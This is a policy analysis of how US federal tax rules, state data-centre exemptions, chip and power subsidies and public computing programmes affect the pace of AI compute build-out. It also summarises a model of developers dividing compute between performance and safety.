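Expensing alone removes the tax on a normal return. If a company also borrows to invest and deducts the interest, the government can end up paying part of the investment's cost.

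Suppose a company that can borrow at 7 percent buys a machine that costs $100 and lasts one year. Expensing saves the company $21 of tax at once, so it needs to borrow only $79. If the machine brings in $106, the company repays $84.53 with interest, pays $21.10 of tax on the $106 minus the interest, and keeps 37 cents. Without taxes, it would have owed $107 on a $100 loan and lost a dollar.

| Tax rules | Return needed to break even |
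|---|---|
| Company deducts the cost as the machine wears out, and deducts interest | 7.0% |
| Company deducts the cost at once, but not the interest | 7.0% |
| Company deducts both the cost at once and the interest | 5.5% |

Either deduction alone does not distort the decision to invest, but together they make some projects that lose money before tax profitable after tax. Batchelder says that tax specialists in both parties have long agreed that the two should not be combined. Taxing lenders on the interest they receive recovers only part of the subsidy, because many lenders, such as pension funds, are tax-exempt. The Congressional Research Service assumes that lenders pay tax on only 30 percent of interest, at an average rate of about 30 percent. On those assumptions, the government gives up 21 cents on each dollar of deductible interest and collects about 9 cents back from lenders.

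Economists compare investments using the marginal effective tax rate, which is the gap between the return an investment must earn before tax and the return savers receive after tax, divided by the pre-tax return. The Congressional Research Service finds a rate of 9.3 percent for equipment that companies buy with shareholders' money, minus 21.2 percent for equipment they buy with debt, and 3.3 percent at the average mix of the two. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that this treatment encourages companies to borrow for AI data centres and adds to financial risk.

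In November 2026, Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center estimated a much larger figure, an effective tax rate of minus 46 percent for computer equipment. Pomerleau (2026) examines the estimate in *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)*. If savers require a 5 percent return after tax, this rate means that a server has to earn only 3.4 percent before tax, beyond what it loses in value. It does not mean that taxpayers cover 46 percent of the server's price. Servers lose about 27 percent of their value each year, and this loss makes up most of their yearly cost, so cutting the required return from 5 to 3.4 percent lowers that cost by only about 5 percent.

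The looser interest limit probably contributes little to this. Brosy cites a 2025 study by Richmond, Goodman and Isen, which used company tax records and found that the tighter limits of the 2017 law had no economically significant effect on investment. But interest rates were very low then, and few of the companies were borrowing nearly as much as today's AI firms, so the effect could be larger now.

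### What companies reported

Company accounts show large falls in tax since the law passed. Amazon's federal tax bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, although its profit rose 45 percent to $89 billion. The company attributed the bill to the changes Congress had made. Meta said faster depreciation had cut its federal tax by $5 billion. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft's current tax fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year.

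Most of these savings are postponed tax. If all of Meta's $5 billion in savings came from servers, the lasting value would be about $0.7 billion, by the same arithmetic as for the $100 server. But a company that buys more equipment every year postpones more tax than it pays back, so its tax bills can stay low for as long as its spending grows.

Reported tax rates can also mislead. Meta's rate was 2 percent for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of an $8 billion benefit after the Treasury relaxed a separate minimum tax on large companies. Gioino calculates that the rate would have been roughly 17 percent without that benefit. A year earlier, Meta reported a quarterly rate of 87 percent. The National Taxpayers Union attributes that rate to Meta writing off about $16 billion of future tax benefits it no longer expected to use.

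Faler reports that corporate tax payments nationwide were down 25 percent, or $96 billion, after a 15 percent fall the year before. AI spending is a large part of the reason, but he also notes that many companies had just finished paying a one-off tax on past overseas profits, and that tariff payments and refunds made the figures harder to interpret. Nobody can yet say how much of the fall comes from AI, because companies pay in quarterly instalments with little explanation.

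### How much equipment the rules add

Additionality is the part of an activity that would not have happened without public support. Matt Gardner of ITEP told Faler that crediting the tax law for the AI build-out "doesn't pass the laugh test". He argues that companies are building because they expect AI to be very profitable, so the tax relief is a windfall. If Gardner is right, additionality is low, and the relief is a poor use of public money but has hardly sped up AI. Critics contradict themselves when they call the same tax break both a pure windfall and a cause of the AI boom.

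Studies of earlier tax breaks suggest they have a small but real effect on investment. Brosy reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects investment to rise 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in the user cost. Zwick and Mahon (2017) found a much stronger response. They compared investment in eligible and ineligible assets between 2001 and 2012, when Congress repeatedly changed how much of an asset's cost companies could deduct at once. When Congress introduced a 30 percent immediate deduction, investment in eligible assets rose 10.4 percent relative to ineligible assets, and the increase to 50 percent in 2008 raised it 16.9 percent. They found little sign that companies had merely made later purchases early.

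| Estimate | Extra investment per 1% fall in user cost | Extra equipment from a 2.8% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Range in many studies | 0.5 to 1% | 1.4 to 2.8% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Zwick and Mahon | 1.5 to 2% | 4.3 to 5.7% |

Furman estimates spending on US data centres at roughly $840 billion a year. If equipment makes up two-thirds of that, it comes to about $560 billion. Expensing would then add between $8 billion and $32 billion of equipment a year, at a lasting cost to the Treasury of about $13 billion. Even at the high end of that range, companies would have bought about 95 percent of the equipment without expensing. Only part of the added equipment would go to frontier developers.

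The lower estimates seem more suitable for AI. Zwick and Mahon found that small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, and the main buyers of AI servers are among the world's largest companies. A 2024 evaluation of the 2017 law by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues likewise found the strongest effects in small, profitable firms that were short of cash. Limited supply is another reason for caution, because a tax break may raise chip prices without putting more chips into use if chipmakers are selling all they can make or a site has no power.

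Large technology companies, however, have less cash than they used to, so postponing their taxes could now affect what they build. Research spending also seems to respond strongly to tax rules. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024), whose early findings Brosy cites, estimate that research-intensive domestic companies cut research by 11 percent when they had to spread the deduction over five years. That drop is large, given that the change raised the cost of research by about 4 percent. Some of it may have been temporary, because companies expected Congress to restore the old rule.

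The deductions favour developers that are already part of a large, profitable company. Google and Meta own many of their chips and have large profits from other businesses, so they can use the deductions immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. If cloud companies passed on none of their tax savings, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay nearly 3 percent more than Google for the use of equivalent equipment. That disadvantage is small compared with differences in access to chips and power.

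### Are the rules neutral?

In *Does the Federal Tax Code Single Out AI for Special Treatment?*, Pomerleau (2026) responds to lawmakers and commentators who say that the government subsidises data centres by pointing out that the rules apply to equipment of all kinds, so a server is treated the same as a tractor or a machine tool. Defenders of expensing add that it corrects an older bias. Michel, in *The "Windfall" Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*, argues that it merely recognises a cost when the company pays it. Writing about automation, the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argues that companies have always deducted wages in full, but when they had to spread the cost of a machine over several years, inflation and delay kept them from recovering its full value.

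Critics of this defence tend to miss that expensing saves companies less per dollar spent on servers than on most other equipment, because companies could already deduct the cost of servers quickly. By Brosy's figures, the gain is about 6.7 percent of the price for an asset with a 15-year depreciation schedule, nearly three times the gain for a server. This supports the defence in one respect, because a Congress that wanted to favour AI chips over other machinery would probably not have chosen this rule.

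Neutral tax rules can still give one industry a large share of the benefit. *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year* (Groz, 2026) finds that companies tied to the data-centre build-out received nearly half of all corporate tax breaks in 2025. They received that share because of how much they bought, which is consistent with Pomerleau's argument. Unless Congress acts, the budget cost and any effect on the pace of AI will grow with the boom.

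The rules also favour equipment over most buildings. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate at 22.1 percent for commercial buildings and 3.3 percent for equipment, so companies gain by classifying parts of a building as equipment. A data centre developer has much more to reclassify than an office developer. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026), written by two tax consultants, notes that equipment can make up as much as 70 percent of a data centre's cost and recommends engineering studies to maximise the deduction.

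The defence is much weaker for the other rules. Expensing combined with deductible interest favours equipment that companies buy with borrowed money. The research credit favours research by design, and it lowers the Congressional Research Service's estimate of the effective tax rate on research to minus 47.2 percent. The usual justification, which Brosy sets out, is that research benefits people other than the company that pays for it, so companies do too little of it. Frontier AI research may well have such benefits, but it also adds to a danger to others. If that hazard externality is larger than the benefit to others, the same reasoning supports a tax.

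A government could restore tax neutrality without rules specific to AI. Gale, Looney and Patel propose extending expensing to all investment and ending the deduction for interest. This would bring the effective corporate tax rate on new investment to zero, however a company finances it. Data centres and all other investments financed with debt would lose their subsidy.

Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to curb tax breaks for investment in data centres. Wyden's August white paper for the Senate Finance Committee (2026) also proposes taxing data-centre operators' gross receipts at a low single-digit rate. The Tax Foundation objects that such plans draw arbitrary lines and could push construction abroad. It also calculates that a 4 percent tax on receipts can take 40 percent or more of a high-expense operator's profit. Wyden's definition covers facilities that mainly hold equipment for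 processing, storing and transmitting digital information, so the tax would raise the cost of keeping hospital records as well as of training a frontier model. It would not change the reward for being first to develop more capable AI.

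## State tax breaks and public support for data centres, chips and power

Federal tax rules apply across the United States, but a state tax break helps only companies that build in that state. It may attract a data centre that would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring state, in which case the country's AI developers have no more compute than they would have had without the tax break. Similarly, some direct public support for chips, sites and power adds computing capacity, while some only changes where it is built.

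### What a sales-tax exemption is worth

Most US states charge sales tax on servers unless the law exempts the purchase. In *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, Hong (2026) counts 36 states with tax incentives for data centres. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, a review of Minnesota's exemption, Justice and Shepherd (2025) cite a count of about 42 states that either exempt data centres or have no sales tax.

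If a state waives a 6 percent tax on the $27 billion of computing equipment in a one-gigawatt campus, the owner saves $1.62 billion, or 4 percent of the campus's total cost of $41 billion. After federal tax, the saving is closer to $1.3 billion, because the owner could have deducted the state tax from its federal taxable profit. That is still about twice what federal expensing is worth on the same equipment. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that repeal could raise costs by upwards of 7 percent. For costs to rise that much in this example, the state would have to tax the equipment at more than 10 percent, or tax building materials and power as well.

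Exempting electricity from tax saves the owner much less. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. At 6 cents each, the bill is roughly $530 million, and a 6 percent tax on it would cost the owner $32 million a year.

Virginia's figures are close to those in the example. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), data-centre operators bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in the 2025 fiscal year and saved $1.94 billion, or 5.9 percent of the purchase price. The operators reported these figures themselves. The exemption also covers replacement equipment, so an owner that renews its servers every five years saves each time. Tenants qualify too, so a developer leasing chips in Virginia can save directly instead of waiting for its landlord to lower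 the rent.

Texas shows how quickly the cost can grow. Its tax exemption for data centres cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). The state comptroller expects it to cost $3.2 billion over the next two years. Three years earlier, the same office had forecast about $180 million for the 2027–2028 budget period. Legislators approved a small tax break when data centres were small, and its cost grew with the industry without anyone voting for a billion-dollar AI subsidy.

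### What states changed in 2026

Several states restricted their data-centre tax breaks in 2026, but some of the changes were smaller than the repeals under discussion. Pennsylvania has not repealed its exemption. The state House voted in June to revoke it (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026), but the final budget left it unchanged, and the only data-centre proposal to become law was a requirement to report energy use (Huangpu, *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched*, 2026). In November, *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026) still described repeal as a possibility.

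Arizona went further with a budget that freezes the sales-tax exemption for data-centre operators through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine temporarily stopped the approval of new exemptions, but companies that already have one will keep it. Those existing exemptions were worth about $2 billion last year (Stein 2026, *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*).

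North Carolina's legislators agreed a budget in July that would end data centres' tax exemption for electricity but keep at least two other tax breaks. Skibell (2026), in *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*, cites a state estimate that this would save about $20 million a year. Governor Josh Stein had asked for a phase-out of all exemptions for large data centres by 2032.

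Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption for data centres and added a tax on the electricity they use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. A one-gigawatt campus at full power would pay about $96 million a year. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Data centres reach that cap when their combined use averages about 6.2 gigawatts, and further growth does not raise the industry's total bill after refunds. Even at the cap, the tax recovers less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025.

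In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end the last tax exemption for new data centres, which covers servers and the labour to install them. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his office expects this to raise more than $25 million a year. (The article wrongly gives Virginia's power tax as $0.11, ten times the rate in the law.) The legislature has not yet voted on the proposal. Texas legislators will also consider limiting or repealing their state's tax breaks for data centres when they meet in January 2027.

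### How much capacity is new

State auditors usually estimate how much building would have happened in their own state without the tax exemption, but to judge its effect on an AI race, we need to know how much would have happened anywhere without it.

Even the narrower estimates disagree widely. JLARC, the research staff of Virginia's legislature, estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Justice and Shepherd used that figure in a 2022 study of Georgia because too few companies had claimed Georgia's exemption to provide data. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) drew on records of 34 Georgia projects and a database of data centres in all 50 states, and lowered the estimate to 30 percent.

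| Place | Year of estimate or period studied | Share of building due to the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 2019 | 90% |
| Georgia | 2025 | 30% |
| Minnesota | 2013 | 50% |
| Minnesota | 2024 | 24% |

The lower estimates seem more reliable. JLARC based its 90 percent on the size of the exemption relative to a data centre's costs, while the Georgia and Minnesota estimates come from a statistical model of where companies built. The model also accounts for rival states' exemptions, which is why Minnesota's estimate falls over time. Earlier research on business incentives in general also supports the lower estimates. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) cites a 2018 study by the W.E. Upjohn Institute, which found that companies would have made the same choice without the incentive 75 to 98 percent of the time.

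Whether the exemption pays for itself depends on which of these estimates is right. Virginia's tax department expects the participating data centres to generate $5.3 billion for the state and its localities over two overlapping five-year periods. If the same data centres had come without an exemption, they would have paid another $3.2 billion in sales tax. On those figures, Virginia gains revenue only if the exemption causes at least 38 percent of the investment, so it would lose money at Georgia's 30 percent.

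But a state can gain from attracting a data centre even if the national total doesn't increase. In 2009, North Carolina and Virginia competed for an Apple data centre. When Apple seemed to prefer Virginia, North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple went there. Virginia then created its own exemption to compete for later projects. Each state had a reason to act, even though neither tax break necessarily led Apple to buy more servers.

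The best-known study of such competition is *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), in which Daniel Wilson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, examined state tax credits for research. A 1 percent fall in the cost of research within a state raised research there by about 2.5 percent in the long run. A similar fall in competing states' costs lowered research in that state by about as much, so the national effect was close to zero. Data centres might respond differently because they need land and power, whereas research teams need skilled people nearby. Still, Wilson's result shows that a tax break can greatly increase activity in one state while barely changing the national total.

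We can estimate a rough upper limit on how much investment Virginia's exemption adds nationally. Without any exemption, the equipment would cost about 6 percent more. If investment falls by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in the yearly cost of equipment, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes, companies would buy roughly 4 percent less.

| Question about Virginia's $33.2 billion of exempt purchases | Answer |
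|---|---|
| How much came to Virginia because of the exemption, at JLARC's 90 percent? | $29.9 billion |
| How much came to Virginia because of it, at Georgia's 30 percent? | $10.0 billion |
| How much is new to the country, at 4 percent? | $1.3 billion |

The last figure assumes that companies would have owed the tax wherever they built. Most could have built in another state with an exemption, so the true addition is probably smaller.

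The same reasoning applies to repeal. If one state ends its exemption, most of the affected projects can move to another. If all states do, equipment costs more nationwide, and purchases might fall by about 4 percent, or a little over $20 billion a year at current spending. Some of that spending would move abroad. States are also more willing to act when others do. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* attributes Virginia's power tax partly to a belief that the industry could no longer credibly threaten to leave, because other states were considering restrictions too.

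Where a data centre is built can still affect when it opens. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) says a building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct, but warns that Virginia will struggle to build enough power plants and lines to meet even half of the expected demand. A tax break that draws a project to a grid with little spare capacity may delay the computing capacity it was meant to encourage.

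### Whether the exemption is a subsidy

Defenders of the exemptions say that sales tax should not apply to servers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* that generally available exemptions for business purchases make the tax system more neutral. A sales tax is meant to fall on consumers. If a cloud company pays tax on a server, it passes the tax on in the rent it charges a software firm, which then raises its own prices. The final customer may then pay sales tax on a price that already includes tax.

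Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions*, calls this "pyramiding" and notes that states have historically exempted the machinery and raw materials that businesses use in production. The Tax Foundation (2025) adds that taxing these purchases turns a tax on consumption into a tax on investment and puts a state's own businesses at a disadvantage.

This is a good argument for exempting all business equipment, but a weaker defence of the exemptions states offer, because, as the Tax Foundation acknowledges, data centres often have to meet conditions to qualify. Minnesota requires at least $30 million of investment in a new data centre within four years, and Georgia requires $250 million in its larger counties. A hospital that buys a few servers of its own could therefore pay the tax while a cloud company does not. A neutral system would treat them the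 same.

Whether the exemption is a subsidy or the correction of a badly designed tax matters for fairness and public budgets, but not for the pace of AI. A server is 6 percent cheaper either way. The exemption can therefore add compute even if Michel's argument is right, though the amount may be small in either case.

### Direct support for chips, sites and power

Governments also pay for capacity directly or help companies get land and power. This support can relieve shortages that a tax break on servers would not, but most of it takes years to produce anything.

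| Measure | Amount | Recipient | Bottleneck it addresses | Delay before capacity appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip-factory tax credit | 35% of eligible factory and equipment costs, with no overall cap | Makers of chips and chipmaking machines | Chip manufacturing in the US | Three to five years for a new factory |
| US chip grants | $39 billion under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act | Chipmakers, including TSMC, Intel and Micron | Chip manufacturing in the US | The same |
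| US federal land | Leases on government sites, with little cash | Data-centre and power developers | Sites with room for power plants | About two years or more |
| US energy loans | $1 billion to restart a Pennsylvania reactor | Constellation, a power company | Electricity supply | About two years |
| Faster US permits | No cash; for projects above 100 megawatts or $500 million | Builders of data centres and power lines | Permission to build | Depends on the wait for power and equipment |
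| EU AI gigafactories | A €20 billion fund when first announced in 2025 | Groups of companies and public bodies | Finance for large European sites | Several years |
| Third Chinese state chip fund | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion | Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers | Advanced chips, which US export controls restrict | Several years |
| Chinese power discounts | Up to half of the electricity bill | Data centres that use Chinese chips | The running cost of less efficient chips | Almost none at existing sites |

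The chip-factory credit, Section 48D of the US tax code, pays $7 billion towards a $20 billion factory. Projects that begin construction after 2026 do not qualify. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, urges Congress to let the credit expire and describes it as a subsidy for data centres. That is only partly right, because the credit goes to chipmakers, whose factories also make chips for cars and phones. AI developers benefit only if the supply of the chips they need increases.

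The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 but didn't begin volume production there until late 2024. When the factory started making wafers for Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, TSMC still had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. More wafers don't give AI developers more compute if packaging capacity is the tighter limit. And if TSMC would otherwise have built the same factory in Taiwan, the public money moved chip production without increasing it, though a government might reasonably pay for that to protect its supply.

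A chip factory begun at the start of Gan's 18-month race would open too late to affect it. Public support matters more if the race lasts a decade. It is also hard to reverse, because a factory subsidised today will still be making chips in the 2030s, even if the government has by then decided to slow AI down.

Land, loans and permits address a shortage that developers face now. In 2025, the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and power plants, and hoped to have the first ones running by the end of 2027. The department's loan to Constellation will help restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, which adds supply, unlike a contract to buy power from a plant that is already running. But Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's power in 2024, a year before the loan, and Constellation had already begun work, so the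 loan itself may have added little beyond cheaper finance.

Europe's gigafactories are less certain to speed up a race. The European Commission first proposed up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and has since enlarged the plan. If chipmakers are selling all they can produce, Europe's purchases leave fewer chips for other buyers, so the programme would change who holds the world's compute more than how much exists. Its effect on a race depends largely on who may use the machines and whether any European developer is close enough to the frontier to compete by using them.

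China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, while the US has the opposite problem. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in China were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips, after technology companies complained that these chips used more electricity than Nvidia's. Suppose a Chinese chip uses 40 percent more power for the same work. With a 50 percent discount, its electricity costs 30 percent less than the foreign chip's would at full price. The discount makes domestic chips more attractive, but it doesn't enable Chinese factories to make chips that are currently beyond them. The state chip fund addresses that limit directly, and has a better chance than the discount of bringing Chinese developers level with American ones. A closer contest could make developers on both sides hurry.

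### How to avoid overstating or missing the effect

Official estimates often start from announced investment, much of which may never happen. In December 2025, Georgia had 63 active data centres, 35 under construction and 249 that companies had only announced, according to Justice and Shepherd. Companies may announce several possible sites and build on only one, or wait years for a power connection.

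Suppose a governor announces $10 billion of data-centre equipment and credits the state's sales-tax exemption. An analyst should make three corrections before adding anything to a forecast of AI compute:

1. Remove what companies are unlikely to build. If half goes ahead, $5 billion remains.
2. Remove what would have come to the state anyway. At Georgia's 30 percent, the exemption attracted $1.5 billion.
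3. Remove what would have gone to another state. If national purchases rise by only 4 percent because of the exemption, about $0.2 billion is new.

Only part of that $0.2 billion would go to frontier developers. The announcement may still be good news for the state, which has gained $1.5 billion of equipment, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI is advancing.

The cash value of public support is a poor measure of how much it speeds up computing. For example, a $1.6 billion sales-tax waiver might lead the owner of a planned one-gigawatt campus to buy 4 percent more equipment, equivalent to 40 megawatts. Over a five-year life, that equipment adds 0.2 gigawatt-years of computing, or none if the site has no spare power. If the campus is ready except for a permit, granting the permit in time for the whole site to open a year sooner brings forward a full gigawatt-year, five times as much, and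 costs the government almost nothing.

A faster permit has that effect only if the permit was what held the project up, and not a wait for transformers or a grid connection. Priority on the grid can also look more effective than it is, because moving one data centre to the front of the queue pushes another one back, while a new power line or power plant lets both open.

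## Public computing programmes and national model contests

In a public computing programme, officials decide who gets the machine time and often what recipients may use it for, whereas a sales-tax exemption goes to anyone who buys enough servers. These decisions can affect an AI race more than the size of the budget does, because the same thousand chips could help a university group study how models fail or help a company train a rival to the leading models.

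### When cheaper compute makes developers safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Two formulas describe what each developer gets for its money:

performance = B × x^β

safety = A × y^α / performance^θ

x is the compute used for performance and y is the compute used for safety. B and A measure how productive each kind of compute is. The exponents β and α set how quickly results grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a developer has to quadruple its compute to double the result. θ (theta) measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer puts more compute into safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier to achieve.

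A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. Its safety is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so a safety of 4 means 4 to 1, or 80 percent. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. Otherwise there is no prize and every developer pays a disaster cost, d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

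(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − cost of compute

The first claim is that when identical developers all pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that safety is proportional to y^α / x^(θβ). If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety is therefore multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When α is greater than θβ, buying more of both kinds makes a developer safer, so cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely.

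Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at θ = 1. A developer that quadruples all its compute doubles its safety if θ is 0, leaves it the same if θ is 1 and halves it if θ is 2. But developers also change how they divide their compute. The table shows the solutions to the equations for two identical developers that would each lose half the value of the prize in a disaster. Every row starts with A set so that the chance of disaster is 19 percent, and then the price of compute halves.

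| θ | Chance of disaster before and after | Safety share before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% → 15% | 29% → 24% |
| 1 | 19% → 19% | 40% → 40% |
| 2 | 19% → 20% | 67% → 73% |

The share of compute that developers give to safety moves in the opposite direction to safety itself. When θ is 0, the developers become safer while giving safety a smaller share, because they have much more compute in total. When θ is 2, they give safety a larger share but end up slightly less safe. An official who judged the subsidy only by the safety share would be wrong in both cases.

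Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which suggests that θ might be low. But that study tested chatbots much weaker than today's models, and a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence about whether developers can control a system that does its own research. The model also doesn't include time, so it leaves out the safety research time lost when developers reach advanced AI sooner.

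### Which developer to help

A government can also discount compute for only one developer. The second claim is that a modest discount can make a disaster more likely, while a sufficiently large one makes a disaster almost impossible. A developer with a modest discount mainly buys more performance, which is harmful if θ is fairly high. If the discount is very large, rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend its discounted compute on safety.

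The second half of this claim would be hard to put into practice. It assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win, but a real company earns more from a better AI system even when it has no close rival. The subsidy would also have to be large enough to make competition hopeless for firms such as Anthropic, whose compute commitments come to roughly $800 billion. Existing public programmes are modest by this standard, and the model gives most reason to worry about subsidies in that range.

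The third claim is about developers that differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. In one of the paper's examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. If θ is low, helping the less productive developer is better, because a wider gap would push it to cut corners. If θ is high, helping the more productive one is better, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ in the example, subsidising neither is safest. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

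Jensen and colleagues' fourth claim only partly supports the idea that a government should help the more careful developer. When only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier than its rival does, it is better to help the rival. If their beliefs are closer together, helping the more careful developer can make things worse. The rule also fails if any developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

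Carefulness can also mean fearing a disaster more, which the model represents as a higher d. Subsidising the less careful developer is then often better. A developer that fears disaster less will cut safety more to keep up, so a lead that relieves the pressure to compete does more to improve its safety. A government that wants to pick the safest laboratory therefore needs to know how each one would behave if it fell behind, which is much harder to find out than what its executives believe.

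Jensen and colleagues checked all four claims numerically but did not prove them. Their solver adjusted each developer's choices in response to its rivals' until no developer wanted to change its own. They repeated this for many combinations of parameters, but the claims could fail at values between those they tested.

### Computing time for people outside the race

Most public programmes avoid the problem of choosing among frontier developers because their users are not trying to build frontier models.

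| Programme | Size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since January 2024 | Time on government supercomputers and donated cloud services; several hundred projects by the end of 2025 | Researchers and teachers at US institutions |
| EuroHPC AI factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | European start-ups, small firms, researchers and public bodies |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge in 2025 | UK researchers, public bodies and smaller companies |
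| IndiaAI | About 38,000 chips by late 2025, at subsidised hourly rates | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies and developers of Indian models |
| Japan's GENIAC | 16 projects in its fourth cycle | Organisations developing foundation models in Japan |
| Beijing's compute subsidies | 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million | Firms offering services based on large AI models |

The Bristol machine is one of Europe's most powerful, but it has only about 0.3 percent as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Individual awards are much smaller. When EuroHPC opened its AI factories to companies, its fast-track route offered up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run 23 chips for three months. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A start-up can use a fast-track award to adapt a model for hospitals or test a new training method, but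 it cannot train a rival to the leading models.

Limiting the size of awards is therefore a simple way to keep a programme out of the race, and it is easier to enforce than a rule about purpose. Academic and applied users rarely need more compute than such a limit would allow. Safety researchers may need an exception, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in large models.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a university group is not a contestant, so giving it compute does not change anybody's chance of winning. If the group publishes a better safety method, A rises for every developer. In the row of the earlier table where θ is 1, doubling A lowers the chance of disaster from 19 to about 13 percent. The chance would fall to 10 percent if developers kept spending as before, but they cut their safety share from 40 to 27 percent. Publicly funded safety research therefore still helps, but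 by less than a laboratory test of the method would suggest. Academic groups also publish ways to make training cheaper, which frontier developers can also use.

Some programmes support model training more directly. In 2025 India gave Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national language model. Since February 2024, Japan's programme has supported developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms adapt. According to METI, the industry ministry, it provides computing resources and hosts a community for the developers. No recipient in either country is close to the frontier. Supporting 16 projects at once also spreads the help more widely than a contest with one or two winners.

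### What compute subsidies do for customers

City governments in China usually subsidise compute so that local firms can offer better AI products. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied whether customers gain from this. They cite Beijing's 100 million yuan subsidy and similar schemes in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu.

In Qian and colleagues' model, one company owns a foundation model and rents out the computing power needed to fine-tune it, or train it further on specialised data. Two competing firms pay for this service to build products, such as legal assistants, that they sell to consumers. The researchers measure consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it.

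They find that compute subsidies increase consumer surplus only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When either is expensive, measures that make firms compete harder on price work better. Measures that make firms compete on quality, such as rules against exaggerated claims, always help consumers. A subsidy that does little for consumers today could therefore start to help them as chips get cheaper.

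This gives a city a reason to check the cost of fine-tuning before it issues vouchers, but it does not show whether subsidising a frontier training run is worthwhile. Fine-tuning vouchers still increase a frontier developer's revenue when firms spend them on its model, but this adds little to the leader's prize unless the city accepts vouchers only for the highest-ranked model.

Beijing's scheme is too small to have much effect on an AI capability race. Its yearly budget is about a tenth of what Minimax alone spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

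### South Korea's national model contest

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build its own foundation models. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. That August, the government selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to eliminate one team every six months. The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected* reports a budget of 200 billion won, about $150 million.

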